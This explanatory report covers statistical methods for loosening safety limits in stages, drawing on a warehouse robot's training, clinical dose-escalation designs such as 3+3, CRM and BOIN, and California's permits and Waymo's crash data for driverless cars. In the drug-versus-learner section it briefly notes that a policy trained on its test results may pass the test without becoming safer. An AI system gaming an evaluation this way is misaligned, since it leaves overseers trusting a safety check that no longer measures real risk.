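| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead and used the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. Without the true probabilities, the agent therefore earned less than half as much reward at about the same level of safety.

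Collecting the first data is more dangerous when the agent starts with less knowledge. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) assume that the agent starts without knowing which transitions are possible. Their first shield allows every action, and only later shields, built from the recorded episodes, prevent violations. A developer can use this method only where early violations do little harm.

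### More robots doing the same job

A developer can also loosen a limit on how much the robot does. For example, the developer might let it work at the same speed for one month, then three, then nine. The new episodes resemble the recorded ones, so the records still apply, but a rare fault has more chances to appear.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a fleet can grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the developer states only part of a prior belief and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. In the simplest form of the method, the developer states P, the probability that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If there is such a fault, it causes a mishap with some unknown probability q per episode.

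Suppose the system has completed T episodes without a mishap. A fault would have stayed hidden for that long with probability x = (1 − q)^T. The probability of a further kT episodes without a mishap is then

(P + (1 − P)·x^(1 + k)) / (P + (1 − P)·x)

The worst case is a fault with an intermediate q, because one with a large q would probably have appeared already and one with a tiny q probably won't appear. The method therefore uses the q that gives the lowest result. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the minimum is 0.94, at x ≈ 0.69, so 1,000 clean episodes support about 5,000 more with 94 per cent confidence.

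Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small fleet of self-driving test cars. The developer is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is negligible for the amount of driving planned, and wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident. These figures give k = 3. One car drives for a month, which supports three more car-months, so three cars drive in the second month and nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 car-months, which support another 39 at the same confidence, or 4.3 months of driving for nine cars. A fleet that keeps growing uses up this allowance sooner. With k = 5, one year of safe operation supports another five years for a fleet of fixed size, but only about a year and five months for one that grows at a constant rate of production.

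The conclusion depends heavily on the prior belief. To be 95 per cent confident about 100 times as much operation as the system has completed, the developer must start with P at about 0.95. Strigini (2025) illustrates how a small doubt about an analysis can dominate the risk estimate. If the analysis gives a mishap probability of 10⁻⁷, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², the developer should assume about 10⁻³.

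A high P is rarely justified for a learned policy. Bishop and colleagues expect one only for simple systems, such as a well-tested safety monitor in a controlled setting like a mine or factory. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. A warehouse robot with a risk of 0.01 per episode would have about ten collisions in 1,000 episodes, so the argument doesn't suit robot A or B when they have just reached the tolerance. It might suit a robot with a simple permanent shield.

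The argument also depends on the job staying the same and the episodes being independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that conservative confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, even if no test fails. A sceptic can explain a very long clean record by supposing that the tests were all alike.

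Safety records from one setting can still be useful in another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. If they are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. But loosening a constraint usually moves a system into more dangerous conditions. A developer can hardly claim to be 90 per cent sure that driving at twice the speed is no more dangerous, and without that confidence, slow episodes can't be used in this way as evidence that fast ones are safe.

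### What a test at the looser level costs

If old records aren't enough to decide whether to loosen the constraint, the developer has to test at the looser level and accept some risk. At episode 3,000, Learner B's risk of a violation at the higher speed is 0.094 per episode, so running all 299 test episodes would cause about 28 violations. But a clean-record test can stop at the first violation, which limits the total to one without affecting the certificate.

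| True violation rate | Violations if run to the end | Violations if stopped at the first | Average length if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 | 28 | 1.00 | 11 episodes |
| 0.03 | 9 | 1.00 | 33 episodes |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.95 | 95 episodes |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 259 episodes |

A test that allows k violations can cause up to k + 1, so a very dangerous policy causes hardly more violations than one at the tolerance, and the test ends sooner. The 1,693-episode test, which good policies pass more often, could cause 11 violations.

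If B took the 299-episode test every 1,000 episodes of training from episode 3,000 to 11,000, it would make nine attempts, cause about nine violations, and almost certainly never pass. Evidence that is easier to gather can show when an attempt is worth making.

After a failure, a developer might fix the fault and restart the count of clean episodes from zero. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix did nothing. They used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. With that prior, if the count restarts, a robot needs 298 clean episodes for a 95 per cent probability that its failure rate is below 0.01. If the whole record is kept, it needs 472 episodes in total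 with no second failure. The cautious method suits a small software patch. After another thousand episodes of training, the old record may overstate or understate the robot's current risk.

### Simulation, supervised trials and small deployments

A test limited to one violation is still dangerous if that violation could kill somebody. The developer can reduce the potential harm by running the test somewhere safer, but safer places usually differ more from the conditions in which the system will be used.

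In a simulator the robot can drive fast as often as the developer likes, and collisions damage nothing, but the certificate then applies only to the simulated warehouse. If 598 clean episodes certify a simulated risk below 0.005, this shows that the real risk is below 0.01 only if the two risks differ by less than 0.005. The coverage problem applies to the simulator too. Tyres that grip at 1 metre a second may slide at 2, so a developer who has compared the simulator with real driving only at low speeds doesn't know how accurate it is at higher speeds.

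A simulator needs much less accuracy to reject a bad policy than to approve a good one. Even if the simulator reproduced only a tenth of B's true risk, B would fail a 299-episode simulated test 94 per cent of the time. So a rough simulator can prevent most of the wasted attempts on the real floor, although it can't justify raising the cap by itself.

A supervised trial takes place on the real floor, with a person following the robot and holding the stop button. If the supervisor prevents nine collisions out of ten and the trial ends at the first violation, testing B causes 0.1 collisions on average. This assumes the supervisor's success rate holds at the higher speed, where there is less time to react. Unnecessary stops make the test harder to pass but don't make the certificate unsafe. The main expense is labour, since 299 ten-minute episodes take about 50 hours.

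In a small deployment, one or two robots work at the higher speed without a supervisor. This gives the most realistic evidence but exposes people to the full risk of each episode. The evidence can still be unrepresentative. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate, and that summer driving is weak evidence about winter driving. The warehouse developer might start on the night shift, when few people are on the floor, but a clean record there would be weak evidence of safety on the day shift. It makes sense to use a small deployment last, after a policy has passed in simulation and under supervision, and to run few enough episodes that the expected harm is acceptable even if the earlier tests were misleading.

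## Dose escalation in clinical trials

Drug developers also have to expose people to a risk to measure it. They start by giving small doses to a few people, then increase the dose and the number of people in stages, under rules for when each increase is allowed.

### Three phases of exposure

In phase I, researchers give a few dozen people increasing doses to find the highest dose that people can tolerate. In phase II, up to a few hundred patients receive a dose based on those results, and researchers look for signs that the drug works. Phase III compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo in several hundred to several thousand patients.

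| Phase | What the developer must show first | People exposed (example) | Harm that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Laboratory and animal results that support a starting dose | 30 | Rates above 9.5% |
| II | A dose that people tolerate | 300 | Rates above 1% |
| III | Signs that the drug works, and reasons for the chosen dosage | 3,000 | Rates above 0.1% |

The last column applies the zero-failure formula at 95 per cent confidence. Each phase can reveal harms that were too rare to appear in the one before.

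The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a trial. FDA training slides list what the plan for a phase I trial must contain, including how the researchers will choose doses, which side effects will limit the dose, and when the trial must stop. For phase III, the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the usual standard that an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. This is like a certificate with δ = 0.025, but for benefit rather than safety.

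### The 3+3 rule

The decision most like raising the robot's speed cap is the move from one dose to the next within phase I. Before the trial, researchers define the dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to count against a dose. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* gives the most common rule, known as 3+3:

1. Give the current dose to three patients. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
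2. If exactly one does, give the same dose to three more patients. If none of those three has a toxicity, move up.
3. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, stop the trial and declare the dose below to be the maximum tolerated dose.

Let p be the true probability of a toxicity at the current dose. The trial moves up straight away if all three patients are well, which has probability (1 − p)³. Otherwise it can move up only if exactly one of the first three has a toxicity, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three are all well. So

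Pr(move up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²·(1 − p)³

| True toxicity rate | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |

This is a performance threshold with a very small window. If three patients have no toxicity, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the toxicity rate is below 63 per cent. Robot B, with a collision risk of 0.094 at episode 3,000, would pass the threshold 92 per cent of the time. Patients with advanced cancer have often accepted such odds because they had no effective alternative, but the people in a warehouse have not agreed to take a comparable risk.

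The rule also has no target rate of toxicity, so it may lead to a dose far from the one the doctors would have wanted. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine* describes a realistic example, a leukaemia trial that targeted a toxicity rate of 33 per cent. The investigators guessed in advance that the five doses would have rates of 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 per cent. The trial did not use the 3+3 rule, but if it had, and the guesses had been exactly right, the results would have been as follows.

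| Dose | True toxicity rate | Chance that the rule selects it | Average number of patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 9% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 16% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 41% | 3.5 |
| 4 (the target) | 0.33 | 26% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5% | 1.3 |

In the remaining 3 per cent of trials, even the lowest dose fails. Few patients here receive too high a dose under the rule, but 10.5 of the 15 patients in an average trial receive a dose below the target. In a trial of a cancer drug, those patients have some of the side effects with less chance of benefit.

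### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 rule ignores everything that happened at other doses. The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all of it, and *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* accordingly classes it among "designs with memory". The leukaemia trial used it in this way:

1. The investigators wrote down their guesses and the target rate.
2. The first three patients received the lowest dose.
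3. A statistical model combined the guesses with the results so far and updated the toxicity rate at every dose, including doses that nobody had received.
4. The next three patients received the dose whose updated rate was closest to the target.
5. The investigators repeated steps 3 and 4 until the trial reached its planned size or met a stopping criterion.

*Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* describes a simple model that raises every guessed probability of toxicity to the same power a, so the trial has only one number to estimate. If a = 1, the guesses are unchanged. A smaller a means every dose is more toxic than expected, and a larger a means every dose is less toxic.

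For simplicity, suppose that a is 0.5, 1 or 2, with each value equally likely at first. Three patients receive the lowest dose and stay well. The probability of this is (1 − 0.05^a)³, which is 0.47, 0.86 or 0.99 for the three values of a. By Bayes' theorem, the values now have probabilities of 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43. Averaged over them, the toxicity rate is 0.28 at the fourth dose and 0.43 at the fifth. The fourth dose's rate is closest to 0.33, so the method would jump there directly from the first dose, based on three patients who had received a tenth as much. Designers commonly forbid skipping a dose. The assumed curve serves the same purpose here as the smoothness limit L did for the robot's speed, and it is just as hard to check in advance.

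Now suppose the trial moves up one dose at a time. The first nine patients stay well, but two of the three at the fourth dose have toxicities. The 3+3 rule would stop there and select the third dose. Under the CRM, the estimated toxicity rate at the fourth dose is 0.31, still the closest to the target, so three more patients receive that dose. This is sensible if the model is right, because a dose with a true rate of 0.33 harms at least two patients out of three about a quarter of the time. The risk is that the model is wrong and three more patients receive a dose that has just harmed two out of three.

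### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design uses data only from the current dose, as the 3+3 rule does, rather than fitting a curve across doses. Unlike the 3+3 rule, it has a stated target toxicity rate and counts every patient treated at that dose. Researchers compare the observed toxicity rate with two boundaries fixed before the trial (*An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*). For a target of 30 per cent, *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives boundaries of 23.6 and 35.8 per cent. If the observed rate is at or below the lower boundary, the next patients get a higher dose. If it is at or above the upper boundary, they get a lower dose. Otherwise, the dose stays the same.

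The lower boundary is the observed rate that true rates of 0.18 and 0.30 would explain equally well:

λ = ln(0.82/0.70) / ln((0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)) ≈ 0.236

The upper boundary comes from the same calculation with 0.30 and 0.42. (The two alternatives, 0.18 and 0.42, are 60 and 140 per cent of the target.) In practice the researchers need only a small table of counts:

| Patients so far at this dose | Move up | Stay | Move down |
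|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 toxicities | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |

A 3+3 trial ends if two of six patients have toxicities, while a BOIN trial collects more evidence at the same dose. OpenAI's rule for widening its simulator's ranges has the same structure as BOIN.

### Which rule finds the right dose

*A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* simulated seven designs, including these three, in 15 scenarios with target rates of 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The 3+3 rule generally selected the right dose less often than the other designs and treated fewer patients at that dose. The CRM did best when the target was 20 per cent, but at the higher targets it did best in only some scenarios. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* summarizes earlier simulations in which the 3+3 rule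 was more likely than model-based designs to give patients too much or too little.

*BE-BOIN* compares newer versions of BOIN and the CRM that allow for late side effects. BE-BOIN selected the maximum tolerated dose in 55.4 per cent of simulated trials on average, and the matching version of the CRM in 52.0 per cent. The CRM version also overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial. Among the scenarios reported in detail, the two with the largest differences had 16.5 and 19.4 patients overdosed under the CRM version, against 9.7 and 13.8 under BE-BOIN. But the CRM version escalates more aggressively, which helped when the highest dose was the right one. It selected that dose in 87 per cent of those trials, compared with 68 per cent for BE-BOIN.

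These success rates are about twice the 26 per cent calculated above for the 3+3 rule, but much of that gap could come from trial size. The simulated trials enrolled about 76 patients each, five times as many as the 3+3 example, and had different toxicity rates. Even so, the better designs chose the wrong dose almost half the time.

The 3+3 rule is still popular. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that its share had fallen only from 88 to 74 per cent. The rule is easy to follow, but only when patients are enrolled in groups of three. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* points out that it doesn't specify what to do with a group of four or five, so investigators have to improvise. BOIN and the CRM can be used with groups of any size.

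### Harm that arrives late

These rules all count only the toxicities that have already appeared. Trials therefore set an observation window, traditionally the first cycle of treatment, which is often 28 days, and count a patient as unharmed only when it ends. This is long enough for older chemotherapy drugs, whose toxicities mostly appear early, but too short for many drugs that act on the immune system. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports that among 576 patients who took nivolumab for melanoma, the median time to a side effect ranged from 5.0 weeks for the skin to 15.1 weeks for the kidneys. A 28-day window would miss more than half of the side effects in either organ.

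A longer observation window makes the trial slower. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* gives an example with a 28-day window and one new patient a week. When the fifth patient arrives, the results of the previous three may still be pending. The researchers can make the fifth patient wait, which prolongs the trial, or count the pending patients as having had no toxicity, which makes the dose look safer than it is.

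The time-to-event CRM avoids this choice by giving each patient without a toxicity a weight w equal to the share of follow-up completed. If the toxicity rate under the model is p, such a patient multiplies the likelihood by 1 − w·p instead of 1 − p. At p = 0.3, a patient with a weight of 0.6 contributes a factor of 0.82, and one with complete follow-up contributes 0.70, so the patient with partial follow-up is weaker evidence against a high toxicity rate. A patient who has a toxicity gets full weight immediately.

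For a head and neck cancer trial that combined a drug with radiotherapy, *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* sets a patient's weight at 60 per cent after 8 weeks, 80 per cent after 12 and 100 per cent after a year. The weight rises linearly between those points, so a patient who is well at 32 weeks has a weight of 90 per cent. Investigators in one trial described in *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* began with the 3+3 rule and switched to the time-to-event method so that they could count late toxicities.

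*BE-BOIN* shows how much time such methods can save. A related design that waits for complete results chose the right dose slightly more often, in 56.1 per cent of trials, but its trials took 36 per cent longer in the first scenario.

In these methods, elapsed time counts as evidence only after a patient has received the drug. Each week after that increases the weight given to that patient's data.

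### The interval between the first participants

In March 2006, researchers in London ran the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. Six healthy volunteers received it almost at the same time, and all quickly developed a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. All of them survived.

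The researchers had taken care over the dose. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, and the volunteers received one five-hundredth of that, according to *TGN1412*. The margin failed because the researchers had assumed that monkeys and people would react to the antibody in the same way. Waiting between volunteers would not have depended on that assumption.

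If researchers treat one new volunteer per interval s and a reaction appears after a delay D, about 1 + D/s people have received the drug when the first falls ill. The reaction to TGN1412 took roughly 90 minutes, so treating a volunteer every ten minutes would expose ten people, more than the trial's whole group, while treating one a day would expose only one. If a reaction took five days, even treating one volunteer a day would expose six.

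After the TGN1412 trial, a British expert group made 22 recommendations, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) later adopted them, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. The EMA published its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in Rennes in 2016 during a trial of BIA 10-2474, and the revision took effect in February 2018. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people, so a good record for similar drugs had not been enough to show that BIA 10-2474 was safe.

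Many trials now treat one or two people before the rest, a practice called sentinel dosing. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* describes a trial of the antifungal drug fosmanogepix in which the first groups had eight participants each. In each of these groups, one participant on the drug and one on a placebo completed seven days of treatment before the other six started. Deploying one or two warehouse robots before the others serves the same purpose.

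### How long to wait

The delay before harm appears justifies a waiting period and should also determine its length. Suppose driving at the higher speed sometimes cracks a wheel, and a cracked wheel makes the robot drop its load an average of ten days later. If the delay is exponentially distributed, a fraction 1 − exp(−t/10) of these accidents happen within t days of the episode that cracked the wheel.

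The robot completes 299 clean episodes, spread evenly over ten days. By the last day, only 37 per cent of the wheel accidents that an average episode could cause would have appeared. The record is therefore equivalent to about 110 fully observed episodes, which puts the upper bound on the accident rate at 0.027 instead of 0.01. If the developer waits another 30 days with the robot at the lower speed, the share rises to 97 per cent and the bound falls to 0.0103.

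Waiting 30 days before the first fast episode would have revealed nothing about the wheels. Waiting does not help with ordinary collisions either, because they are visible at once. The calculation also depends on knowing how long cracked wheels take to fail. If they took 100 days on average, the same 30-day wait would leave the bound at 0.034, and the developer would have no sign that anything was wrong.

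Regulators also match the length of follow-up to the product. In November 2026, the FDA published *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), a draft open for comment until January 2027. It recommends a toxicity window of at least one treatment cycle and about 90 days of follow-up after treatment ends, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026). Follow-up is at least five years for radioactive products and can last up to 15 years for gene therapies.

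### What regulators currently ask for

That draft lets developers choose between rule-based and model-based escalation if they specify the design in advance. It also makes the pace of escalation depend on early side effects. A trial may begin with one patient per dose, but it should generally switch to larger groups, for example of at least three patients, after any side effect of moderate severity or worse.

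The FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods lists both the CRM and BOIN as dose-finding designs and notes that the agency has designated BOIN as fit for purpose in phase I cancer trials. For trials that support approval, the draft allows a success criterion of the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the benefit, a is the smallest benefit worth having, and c is a required probability. Developers must choose and justify the prior beliefs used to calculate Pr(d > a) before the trial. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for drug regulators, covers late-stage trials that change after an interim look at the data. EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* specifies that developers must also plan these possible changes beforehand.

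The FDA has also drafted guidance on starting doses for drugs with complex mechanisms, mainly those that should start at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. OncoDaily's *FDA Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development* (2026) describes the guidance as part of a move away from relying mainly on animal toxicity studies, which had failed to predict the reaction to TGN1412.

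FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) also questions whether escalation should aim for the maximum tolerated dose. It explains that this goal made sense for older chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually worked better. Many newer drugs work about as well at lower doses, and patients may take them for years, so a mild but constant side effect can matter more than a brief severe one. The FDA therefore recommends randomly assigning patients to several dosages and comparing the results before approval, with stopping rules set in advance. The warehouse robot may likewise deliver few more goods at the highest speed that passes a safety test than at a slower one, especially if it often has to brake.

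### Where a learner differs from a drug

The CRM can combine data from patients treated a year apart because the drug does not change during the trial. Training changes a robot's policy, so a model fitted to the robot's old episodes would estimate the risk of policies that no longer exist. But a speed that is too dangerous now may become safe with more training, which gives the developer good reason to test it again. A 3+3 trial never returns to a dose it has rejected, since the dose remains too toxic. The 3+3 rule makes no allowance for repeated attempts, so the developer would have to add a correction for them.

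Patients are also roughly independent of one another, so a trial with 30 patients tests the drug on 30 different livers. A hundred robots that run the same policy share all its flaws, and a single wet floor could expose the same flaw in every robot that crosses it. The difference is one of degree, since all six TGN1412 volunteers shared the biology that made the antibody dangerous. Staggering the starts limits the harm in both cases, as long as the problem appears in the first robot or volunteer before the others start.

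Patients and investigators in a drug trial may expect more from a higher dose, so the FDA suggests considering whether to hide the dosage from them. The drug itself does not change in response to testing, so drug trials have no safeguard against a problem that can arise with a learned policy. If the developer uses test results to decide what to train next, the policy may improve on the test without becoming safer in the warehouse.

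## Road testing of automated vehicles

Most companies that test automated vehicles on public roads start with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Removing the driver loosens the constraint, much like switching off a robot's shield, and raises similar problems. The test miles show how the car and its driver perform together, and the software keeps changing during testing.

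### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each of three stages. First, the manufacturer tests its cars with a safety driver. Then it tests them with nobody in the driver's seat, although staff can help remotely. The third stage, deployment, covers driving outside a test programme. The manufacturer may carry passengers during testing but can't charge them.

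Manufacturers did not always have to go through the stages in order. According to the legal site Mondaq, the older rules let a company apply to deploy vehicles without having held a testing permit, and they set no minimum mileage. The California DMV changed both in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table gives the main conditions for ordinary cars from the DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The minimums for heavy trucks are ten times as high.

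| Step | Minimum miles on public roads | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a driver | None | Safety case, tests under controlled conditions |
| Test without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | Safety case, record of miles, system failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 more, without a driver | Safety case, record of miles, collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |
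| Extend a driverless testing permit | 25,000 with a driver | Safety case, updated record |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An extension might cover a new area, a new type of road, different hours, or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher.

The minimums are set in miles rather than months, and in effect they are fixed schedules with N = 50,000. Manufacturers must also provide the evidence of performance in the last column, but it has no pass mark. For example, they must report system failures, but no particular number of failures leads to a refusal. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as Inside Global Tech points out. California therefore combines a minimum distance with official judgement, without a performance threshold or a certificate.

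Completing the minimum distance is, by itself, very weak evidence that a car is safe. Human drivers in the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would have a 39 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, even with no help from a safety driver. The minimum does give the DMV a record to examine and prevents a manufacturer from removing the safety driver in the first week.

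The rules also don't tie the miles to one version of the software. A manufacturer must list the version in each test car, but a software update isn't one of the changes that require another 25,000 miles before driverless testing can continue.

The DMV can tighten the limits again by reducing a fleet's size, area or hours, or by requiring a person in the car. It lifts a restriction once the manufacturer shows that it has fixed the problem. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it must act at once if somebody could be severely injured before an investigation ends.

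### What disengagement rates measure

For years, California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements to the DMV. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology failed, or because safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. The number of disengagements per 1,000 miles is similar to the intervention rate of a robot in training, except that the backup is a human driver.

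Disengagement rates varied widely between companies. The Verge reported that in 2019 the delivery company Nuro had 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles, or 0.49 per 1,000 miles, while another company had 10.6 per 1,000 miles. Chance can't explain this 21-fold difference, because if disengagements occur independently, Nuro's 34 are consistent with true rates of about 0.34 to 0.69. But the difference doesn't show that Nuro's software was safer.

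Companies may have counted different events as disengagements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The old regulation itself covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. A company that followed the broader reading would have reported more disengagements with the same software.

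Companies also test in different places. According to Waymo, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a company moved its test cars from one city to the other, its disengagement rate would probably change too, though not necessarily by the same factor.

The safety drivers' caution may matter even more. Suppose two companies use identical software, which would crash once in 10,000 miles if nobody intervened. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 20 times in 10,000 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over twice. The takeover rates are 2 and 0.2 per 1,000 miles, although the software is equally dangerous. The second company's drivers also have less time to react, so its lower rate may come with more crashes.

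In this example, at most one of the first company's 20 takeovers prevented a crash. Engineers can try to identify it by simulating what the car would have done next, but then the count depends on the simulator.

The DMV dropped disengagement reporting in the 2026 rules because it had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report each time a safety driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably. They must report the failure even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. For driverless cars, they must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

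The new measure, which companies had asked for during the consultation, excludes routine takeovers, but companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. If software that is working normally misjudges a gap in traffic, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Collisions and hard braking are harder to dispute because the car's sensors record them, although a count of hard braking misses the times when the car should have braked and didn't.

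Disengagement reports also covered only a small part of driverless driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), test cars in California drove about 9.07 million miles in the 2023 reporting year, 3.27 million of them without a driver. Waymo alone now drives more than 4 million miles a week without a driver, mostly in commercial service, where nobody is in the driver's seat to disengage the software.

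### The 275-million-mile calculation

Crashes are what people care about, but the worst ones are rare. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure formula gives the number of miles n that the cars must drive without a death:

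n ≥ ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. In 2016 the leading developer had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the injury rate is below the 2013 human rate of 77 per 100 million miles would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

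Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate a car's safety before release by test driving alone. In their calculation, they assume that crash-free driving is the only evidence and that neither the car nor its use changes. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends the conclusion under those assumptions. Developers with good evidence from simulation or engineering analysis may need fewer miles, but if they update the software every month, not all the miles they have driven are relevant.

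The result also means that the public will have to share the road with driverless cars before anyone knows how often they kill people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the arguments for and against releasing them early. Early release might help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

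### Waymo's driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police reports and official estimates of distance driven. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the table below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact.

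| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Errors in the benchmark are a more serious concern. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

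Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on road safety today, but a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. Waymo doesn't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, and the crash data are public, so others can check the counts. A comparison over 56.7 million miles, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo also cites the paper's reductions of 92 per cent in crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent in injury crashes at intersections. The overall pattern has held as the distance has grown almost fivefold.

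Some outcomes are still too rare for firm conclusions. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in three cities, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly between them.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | below 0.0001 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
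| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.15 |

An average human driver would match the Atlanta result about one time in seven. The evidence was weaker when CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted Waymo's earlier figure of about 1.2 expected crashes, which gives a 30 per cent chance of none. The comparison for head-on crashes with an airbag deployment is also uncertain. Waymo had 9 against an expected 13, and it doesn't report the difference as statistically significant.

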